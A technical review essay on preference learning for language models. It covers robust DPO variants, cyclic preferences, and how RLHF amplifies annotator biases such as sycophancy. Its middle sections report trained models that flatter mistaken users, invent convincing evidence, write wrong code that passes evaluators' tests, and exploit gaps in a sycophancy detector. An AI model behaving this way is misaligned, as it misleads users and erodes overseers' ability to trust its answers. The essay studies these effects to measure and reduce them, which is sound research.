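Fujisawa and colleagues want a wrong label's influence to fall to zero as the label becomes more extreme. They proved that DPO, robust DPO and three other variants lack this property. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's weight in training by the probability that the model gives that label, raised to a power (2 by default). A label that the model gives a probability of about 0.05 then has a weight of about 0.002 instead of 0.95.

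This assumes that wrong labels are very improbable under a model that has learned the truth. That is reasonable for clear pairs, but in a close call the wrong label is nearly as probable as the right one.

At the default power, the training loss also discards information about how strongly people prefer an answer. The losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same total, so when people compare one pair repeatedly, the average loss is lowest if the model is certain of the majority's choice. A 60:40 split and a 95:5 split therefore both push the model towards certainty.

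The table shows the difference each method would fit for the two opening cases, given unlimited comparisons of the same pair.

| Loss | Random flips (true difference 1) | Shared bias (true difference 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.78 | −0.50 |
| Corrected for 10% flips | 1.00 | −0.63 |
| R3M with κ = 0.5 | 1.21 | −0.83 |
| Hölder-DPO with its default power | Rises without limit | Falls without limit |

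The ordinary fit already had the order right when labels were flipped at random. If the annotators share a bias, each of these robust methods strengthens the wrong order, because the correct labels are in the minority and look like the errors. (At κ = 0.8, R3M gives the same answers as the ordinary fit.) Robust methods can do better on a real dataset if the annotators' mistakes are confined to some pairs, since the model can detect those mistakes using what it learned from the other pairs.

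### Tests on simulated and real mistakes

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robot tasks with known rewards, using three kinds of simulated annotator at three error levels each. R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings. On a four-legged robot task with a high level of random error, it earned 66% of the return possible with the true reward, compared with 53% for the ordinary loss. R3M also helped when annotators gave too much weight to the end of each clip, although that error can affect every comparison. But the researchers tuned the methods using the robots' true performance, which favours R3M because it has an extra setting. A developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't tune the methods this way.

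One kind of simulated annotator got the clearest comparisons wrong. When these errors made up about 25% of the labels, the ordinary method achieved at most 21% of the possible return on any task, and R3M at most 26%. But Wu found that errors on clear pairs did less harm than errors on close ones, so the most harmful kind of error seems to depend on the setting.

On language tasks, Bukharin and colleagues added outlier terms to DPO and had Claude 3 compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The version with outlier terms won 64% of the time on HH dialogues, against 60% for ordinary DPO. On summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. These are modest gains on real human labels, though Claude 3 may share some of the annotators' biases.

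Nobody knows how many of the HH labels are wrong, and estimates vary widely. R3M marks 1.2% as outliers, Wu infers 10–15% from the low agreement between researchers and annotators, and Hölder-DPO's estimate is about 25%. Each figure depends on what the method counts as an error. When Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a film review dataset, Hölder-DPO's estimate ranged from 24% to 44%, depending on the power used.

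Fujisawa and colleagues also read some of the HH comparisons that their method flagged. In many of them, both answers went along with a request that an assistant should refuse. Annotators may label these comparisons inconsistently because both answers are bad. Removing the flagged comparisons improved the results of every method tested, with GPT-4 as the judge, but it probably also removes some of the evidence about when to refuse.

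The 2021 benchmark *B-Pref* gave researchers a common set of simulated teachers for tests like these. According to Lindner and El-Assady, its teachers make mistakes, skip comparisons between very similar or very different clips, or give too much weight to what they saw most recently. The simulation includes the true reward function, so researchers can measure how much reward an algorithm loses.

Lindner and El-Assady consider the benchmark a promising step but object that its teachers aren't based on research into cognitive biases and that it uses no human data. The criticism is fair and applies equally to R3M's simulated annotators and the random flips in the other experiments. A method that copes with all of these could still fail when annotators defer to a confident answer or favour a long one. Weighting labels by an annotator's estimated bias would require human data that these simulations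 don't provide.

### Preferences that no reward function fits

The Bradley–Terry model can be wrong even when every label is right. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match these majority preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

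In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use the triangle-curl to measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference in their rewards. The log-odds around any cycle of three answers therefore add up to zero, because (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0. If each answer in the cycle instead beats the next 73% of the time, the log-odds add up to about 3. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over randomly drawn triples, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

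A large enough network can provably bring DPO's loss to within triangle-curl/24 of the lowest possible loss. If the actual and predicted probabilities all stay away from 0 and 1, the remaining gap is also at least some fraction of the triangle-curl, however large the network. For the 73% cycle, with answers drawn at random from the three, the triangle-curl is 2, so the upper bound is 2/24, or about 0.083. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, which leaves a gap of 0.074.

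Random label flips can produce preference frequencies that no set of rewards reproduces exactly under the Bradley-Terry model, even when the preferences aren't cyclic. Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. With 10% of labels flipped, the frequencies imply a difference of 1.42 for each of these pairs. The difference between A and C should then be 2.84, but the frequencies imply 2.05. The fitted rewards still rank A, B and C correctly.

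An uneven cycle of preferences shows how the main methods differ. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time, and the data include each comparison equally often.

- **Reward modelling** ranks A first, because A wins most often on average. Strong training on that reward produces A almost every time, although people prefer C to A.
- **DPO** gives the same ranking if the language model is flexible enough.
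- **IPO** (identity preference optimisation), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, works with win rates instead of log-odds. It favours answers that often beat those of a fixed comparison model. If that model gives the three answers equally often, A is again the best choice, with an average win rate of 60%.
- **Nash learning**, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a model to predict the win rate of any pair without giving each answer its own reward. It then looks for a mix of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. Here the mix is C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each.

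Nash learning seems the most sensible of these when preferences are cyclic, because people wouldn't prefer any single alternative to what it produces. The ranking from the other three also depends on which pairs people compare. In the 73% cycle, if nearly all comparisons are between A and B, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers A, C, B, even though people prefer B to C.

Working with win rates also helps when flips are random. A flip rate of 10% moves every win rate 20% of the way towards 50%, so IPO's targets all shrink in proportion and the Nash mix doesn't change. But a shared bias changes the win rates themselves, and in the second opening case all four methods favour B. IPO also has a weakness because its loss is a squared error: the more a label contradicts the model, the more it influences training, with no upper limit. Of the five existing losses that Fujisawa and colleagues analysed,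 only IPO had this problem.

### When DPO and RLHF give different results

DPO can go wrong even if every label is sound and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 2 (good), 3 (best) and 1 (poor). The model has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives these answers probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^−θ : 1, starting at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. It therefore can't make the good answer more likely than the poor one without making the best one less likely.

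Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the good answer and the poor one. People choose the good answer 73% of the time, and DPO raises θ to match. At λ = 0.5, the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead and raise the average reward to about 2.13. If most comparisons had been between the good answer and the best one, DPO would also have lowered θ.

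The difference arises because DPO has to express the rewards through the language model's own probabilities, and the example's model is too simple to do so. A real language model has billions of parameters, but there are still far more possible prompts and answers than it can treat independently. Some mismatch is therefore likely, although the example doesn't show how large it would be.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training answer and restricts these numbers so that they shouldn't change the solution RLHF would reach. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset, and its score on exam questions rose from 25% to 27% with DPO, 32% with IPO and 39% with AuxDPO. The improvement with AuxDPO is large, but it doesn't confirm their explanation, because the added numbers resemble R3M's outlier terms and may have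 helped by absorbing wrong labels instead.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only if the starting model is good enough. The optimal RLHF model adds λ times the reward difference to the starting model's log-odds for the better answer, which may still leave the worse answer more likely.

Suppose the model starts by giving the better answer a probability of 1% and the worse one 10%, so the log-odds of the better answer over the worse are −2.3. If the reward difference is 1 and λ = 1, training raises the log-odds to −1.3, and the worse answer is still 3.7 times as likely. DPO's loss still falls, because it measures improvement over the starting model.

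The example is best read as showing that a lower DPO loss doesn't mean the model now favours the better answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO optimise different objectives in such cases, but the final log-odds of −1.3 are RLHF's solution, so RLHF leaves the worse answer ahead too. Chen and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same solutions if the language model can represent every behaviour that the reward models under consideration would lead to.

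Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that pushes the model to make each chosen answer more likely than the rejected one, whatever the model's initial preference. That would fix the example, but it relies more heavily on each label being correct. If annotators chose the worse answer because it was longer, the constraint would push the model to make that answer the more likely one, even if the model had started with a strong and correct preference for the other.

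## How optimisation enlarges a bias that annotators share

When annotators share a bias, the reward model learns it, and training can then make the behaviour they favour far more common. Researchers have studied this most closely for sycophancy, in which an AI system goes along with a user even when the user is wrong.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and 40% of the starting model's answers agree with it while 60% correct it. If agreement earns 0.5 extra reward and the answers are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5λ). The share of answers that agree rises to 52% at λ = 1 and 83% at λ = 4. A Bradley–Terry fit gives agreement this 0.5 advantage when annotators choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, so even a mild preference among annotators can have a large effect.

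### Do people prefer answers that agree with the user?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used the results to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

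In another test, crowdworkers saw two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions and chose between one that explained the user's mistake and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They couldn't look anything up, and each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so some people may have been fooled even if they didn't like agreement for its own sake.

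Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied it to HH, Chatbot Arena (where users compare answers to their own prompts) and Community Alignment (which has annotators in five countries). The last column of the table below excludes ties.

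| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | How often the more agreeable answer won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was only 3 points in HH, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

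Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that annotators teach models to flatter. This seems right, but even a weak preference can matter after training. A 59% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36. At λ = 4, that difference would raise the 40% in the opening example to nearly 75%. This estimate is rough because the win rate also reflects justified agreement and other differences between the answers.

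People seem to like agreement more when the conversation is about their own lives. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say they did so because it understood them best, rather than because it gave the most useful advice.

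More flattery doesn't always win more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary AI system averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, higher than two deliberately sycophantic versions. A system with an objective manner averaged 3.76 and 3.73.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much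 on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that the problem can occur in a widely used product, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

Before release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. The user trial relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal the bias.

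### When training makes a behaviour more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward increases agreement with mistaken users. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. If training reaches the best possible model for a given λ, then for each prompt:

change in share that agrees = Cov(A, exp(λ · r)) / average of exp(λ · r)

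The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. If exp(λ · r) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections, the covariance is positive and agreement becomes more common. In the opening example at λ = 1, the covariance is 0.156 and the average is 1.26, so the share of agreeing answers rises by 0.156 / 1.26, or about 12 percentage points.

Under weak optimisation, exp(λ · r) is close to 1 + λ · r, and the condition becomes simpler. Let p be the share of starting answers that agree:

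change in share ≈ λ · p · (1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

The direction then depends only on the gap between the two means. At λ = 0.1, the opening example gives a rise of 1.2 percentage points.

Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the change in how often the model agrees. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while one in 20 agreeing answers earns 3 and the rest earn 0. Corrections score much higher on average, and the share of answers that agree falls from 40% to 32% at λ = 1. But at λ = 2 it rises to 66%, because training increasingly favours the few highest-scoring answers. A developer who tested only light training would think the reward discouraged sycophancy. Similarly, a few excellent corrections can eventually outweigh an average preference for agreement.

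### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They define a bias statistic:

B = average of log( P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred) )

The average covers all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting model would produce each answer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, B equals the gap in mean reward. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every pair, B is 0.5, as in the opening example.

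Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative B. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but B is −0.09, so light training would make agreement slightly less common.

If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, B and the reward gap can have opposite signs, but a large enough B still guarantees a positive gap. For example, if the true and fitted probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and differ by 2 percentage points on average, any B above 0.22 is enough.

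Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The small gap in Community Alignment doesn't settle whether they are right, because the datasets differ in many other ways. A direct test would have both the prompt writers and independent annotators judge the same answers.

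### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also apply optimisation pressure without further training, by generating N answers and using the one the reward model scores highest. This is best-of-N selection, and its effect has a similar form:

change in share that agrees = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the top-scoring answers, so the result depends on whether agreement is common among them.

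Suppose rewards for corrections are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rewards for agreeing answers between 0.5 and 1.5. If 40% of the starting answers agree, the selected answer agrees 58% of the time at N = 2, 75% at N = 4 and 98% at N = 16.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the reward gap is, using questions from general-knowledge, maths and common-misconception datasets. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers using three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

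The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant.

These figures are only a rough estimate of how often reward models favour mistaken agreement. The paper acknowledges that the instructions may have changed the answers' tone or length as well as their position. It also lists a prompt template in which the user suggests the correct answer, and agreeing with that user isn't a mistake.

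The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different language model. As N increased, agreement with users rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This is partly to be expected, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but it shows that a reward gap measured on one model's answers can predict how agreement changes in another's. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than its starting model, though this alone doesn't show that a reward gap was responsible.

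An average over all prompts can hide the problem. Suppose agreement raises the reward by 0.5 on 35% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest. At λ = 4, agreement falls from 40% to 34% overall but rises to 83% on the prompts where it is rewarded.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common:

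penalty = (1/λ) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(λ · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the opening example, the penalty is 0.5 at every λ, and the share of agreeing answers stays at 40%. Among models that agree no more than the starting model did, the one trained with this penalty is the closest, as measured by KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty doesn't remove the starting model's existing sycophancy.

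Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They didn't test this, but they cite earlier work in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The penalty requires detecting both false beliefs and agreement with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, which checks for both, matched the majority label of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 examples. That is good for measuring sycophancy but may not be enough for training against it.

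Suppose a detector misses one in ten agreeing answers, perhaps because they only hint at agreement. If we add a fixed penalty of 0.5 to the opening example, the missed answers avoid it and keep their full advantage. They grow from 4% of all answers to 24% at λ = 4 and 86% at λ = 10, where 91% of answers agree with the user and the detector misses nearly all of them. Shapira and colleagues warn about this risk because agreement is often implicit and training can exploit any systematic error in the detector.

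### Length, assertiveness and AI judges

The covariance condition applies to any feature of an answer. Training increases average length, for example, if longer answers tend to have higher exp(λ · r). Suppose the lengths of a model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words, and annotators unknowingly give a bonus of 0.2 for every extra 100 words. If nothing else in the reward is related to length, the average answer grows by 20 words at λ = 1 and 80 words at λ = 4.

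Annotators also favour assertive answers, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found by varying how assertive the answers were. Assertiveness distorted their judgements of which answers contained errors, so asking annotators to check facts separately may not remove the bias. The paper offers preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness disproportionately.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or AI models could avoid annotators' biases, but AI judges can have a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, yet the instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

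They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI judge that followed these instructions. For each of 20 values, they compared a run that emphasised the value with one that emphasised its opposite. The table shows how much more often, on average, the model agreed inappropriately with users after the first kind of run.

| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
| --- | --- |
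| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

This is the clearest evidence here that a bias grows as training continues, because the paired runs differed only in the judge's instructions. The final difference is modest (39.9% against 36.9%), even though the researchers searched for values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

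### Are people easier to fool after RLHF?

If a reward model misses the same errors that people miss, training could produce wrong answers that are harder for people to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each one. The other wrote programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

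For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. In the table, a false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
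| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, although the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators' judgements were less accurate than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even when it was wrong.

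Later work casts serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploiting flaws in the reward. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The percentages in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, but one failed replication doesn't show that the effect never occurs.

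### Which errors remain after training

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies the argument to AI systems that do safety research. It focuses on tasks with no clear criteria for success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval penalises the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain an obvious error that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10% contain a subtle error that they catch 10% of the time. Training then makes the model produce each kind of answer in the same proportion as it appeared among the answers reviewers approved. The table shows what reviewers find if they check the model's answers again after each round.

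| | Answers with errors they catch | Answers with errors they miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 37% | 13% |
| After one round | 7% | 13% |
| After two rounds | 2% | 13% |

The model's total error rate has fallen from 50% to about 15%, but reviewers would think it had fallen from 37% to 2%, because they miss as many errors as before. Developers might then trust the system with work where an unnoticed error does more harm.

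The paper argues from theory and doesn't measure this concentration in real safety research. It also says that AI systems may make mistakes unlike people's, which reviewers would be less practised at spotting. It notes that many errors in current systems are still relatively easy to catch, but that this may change as the systems take on work that is harder to check.

### When amplification doesn't occur

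Training doesn't amplify a behaviour if the reward is unrelated to it. Annotators' random mistakes, for example, don't create a preference for agreement, so they don't lead to more sycophancy as λ rises.

A reward that accurately measures correctness also prevents the problem, because agreeing with a false belief then lowers the score. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This works only for tasks with checkable answers, and a test that covers only the easy cases misses errors in the harder ones.

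Even a reward model that sometimes favours sycophancy can reduce it overall. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 for best-of-N selection, they found that responses became less likely to match a user's stated belief or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give more positive feedback on work the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be its only source.

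Finally, amplification is small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues say that amplification effectively disappears when the model is confident in its own knowledge, but whether it does depends on how strong the training is. The table again assumes that agreement earns 0.5 extra reward.

| Share that agrees at the start | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
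| 40% | 52% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |

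## Estimating how rational the annotator is

An algorithm that knew a person's biases could correct for them when inferring what she wants. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a person's goals can't be separated from her biases using her behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is the process that turns her goals into actions, biases included. Suppose an annotator picks answer A over answer B 73% of the time. At least three such descriptions of her predict this equally well.

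| Description | What she wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational, with a goal | A, by 1 | Boltzmann-rationally, with β = 1 |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | B, by 1 | Favours what she likes less, as if β = −1 |
| Habit, with no goal | Neither | Picks A 73% of the time, whatever the rewards |

An assistant that believed the first description would give her A, and one that believed the second would give her B. Under the third, the choice between A and B wouldn't matter.

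More data on the person's behaviour doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Every reward function still fits that behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function that fits is at least half the worst possible loss.

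### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

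The habit explanation is barely longer than that minimum, since it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero. A crude version of the rational explanation is nearly as short. It consists of a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, plus the rule that she always takes the highest immediate reward. Negating the rewards and having her always take the lowest gives an equally crude anti-rational version.

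A realistic description of the annotator would be something like "she wants accurate answers but overrates long ones by this much". Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a full account of this kind is much longer than the crude ones. It would have to explain, for example, why anchoring on an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

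The result they did prove is still troubling because, given a reasonable programming language, reversing both signs in the realistic description produces another description of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. Even a small difference in length could matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But which version is shorter depends on the programming language, and a small difference wouldn't rule out the habit explanation.

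People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that nobody can deduce these assumptions from observation alone. A positive β is one such assumption.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can help too. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and expect to, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to, because he seems confident. She calls in either case, but knowing her reasoning would tell us which she wants. Annotators' stated reasons are a poor substitute for their actual reasoning, since participants in Wu's experiment readily justified answers they had rejected.

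### Assuming which biases are possible

One approach is to list the likely biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically, which makes them give in to immediate temptations. Its algorithm uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error together.

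Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café five steps away, and her route passes a donut shop three steps away. The café is worth 10 to her and the donut shop 6. If she divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t, the café looks better at the start (1.67 against 1.5). Two steps later, the donut shop looks better (3 against 2.5), so she stops there. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she didn't foresee the change. A sophisticated person with the same preferences would take a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

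In one experiment, an algorithm received three episodes in which someone ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. A model that ignores temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café trip as random error. The model that accounted for temptation gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought she preferred the café. This is weak evidence that most people share the inference, because 50 coin tosses would come up at least 54% heads about a third of the time. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 points, but for a sample of 50 it should be about 14. The result does suggest that people don't simply count choices. It doesn't show whether either inference was correct, since the person was fictional. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human opinion.

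A milder form of the ambiguity also remained. When another group had to explain the detour to the donut shop without knowing the person's history, some wrote that she gave in to temptation. Others thought she didn't know a nearer donut shop was open, or liked the farther one better. The algorithm ranked the same three explanations as most plausible. A list of possible biases therefore narrows the explanations without always leaving only one, and an algorithm that relies on it can't identify a bias missing from the list.

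### Learning the bias from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing a person's biases by training a neural network to imitate how she plans. They still had to assume that she plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that they knew her reward function in some of those tasks or that she plans nearly optimally.

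Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people navigating small grids. Six always took the action that seemed best to them, although five of these had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six valued actions in the same ways but chose with Boltzmann noise. For each method, Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward an agent would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred goal. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

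| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to plan Boltzmann-rationally | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learned the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

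Learning the planner without known rewards did about as well as picking the better of the two standard assumptions for each group. Learning it with known rewards scored several points higher when people were noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of neural networks outweighs the benefit of learning biases, since an exact calculation did better even when its assumptions were slightly wrong. Their conclusion holds only for the people without noise, because the exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner when people were noisy.

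Without the near-optimal starting point, the inferred goals earned only about 3% of the available reward. Yet for people who planned optimally, this version predicted their actions on new grids better than the others did, at 72% against 64% for the version with the starting point. The exact calculation predicted those people's actions worst, even though it recovered their goals best. These results are what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect, and they mean that a developer can't check inferred goals by testing how well they predict behaviour.

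All of these people were simulated, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A more modest approach keeps the Boltzmann-rational formula and estimates only β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted a separate β for each type of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops), because steering a robot well can be much harder than saying which of two routes is better. They first asked for feedback on tasks with a known reward function and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function.

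Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth 2 less to her than the alternative. At β = 1, the formula gives this mistake a probability of 12%. At β = 5, it is about 0.005%, so an algorithm that assumes β = 5 will nearly rule out her true reward function after one mistake. Underestimating β mostly makes the algorithm learn more slowly. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the algorithm assumes.

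A low guess can still do harm when the algorithm decides what to ask. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were noisy, but less informative when they were nearly rational. A noisy demonstration is a nearly random pick from a huge number of routes, many of which reveal little, whereas the algorithm can choose to compare two informative routes. In one simulation where people were very reliable at comparisons and very poor at demonstrations, using the same default β for both made the algorithm ask worse questions.

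Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave 25 comparisons and 25 demonstrations. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations, made little difference for comparisons, and helped most when the algorithm could choose between the two. The sample was tiny, and the researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls hard to use precisely. The method also requires people to act on a reward function they have been given, which is easy on a coloured grid but hard when judging most advice.

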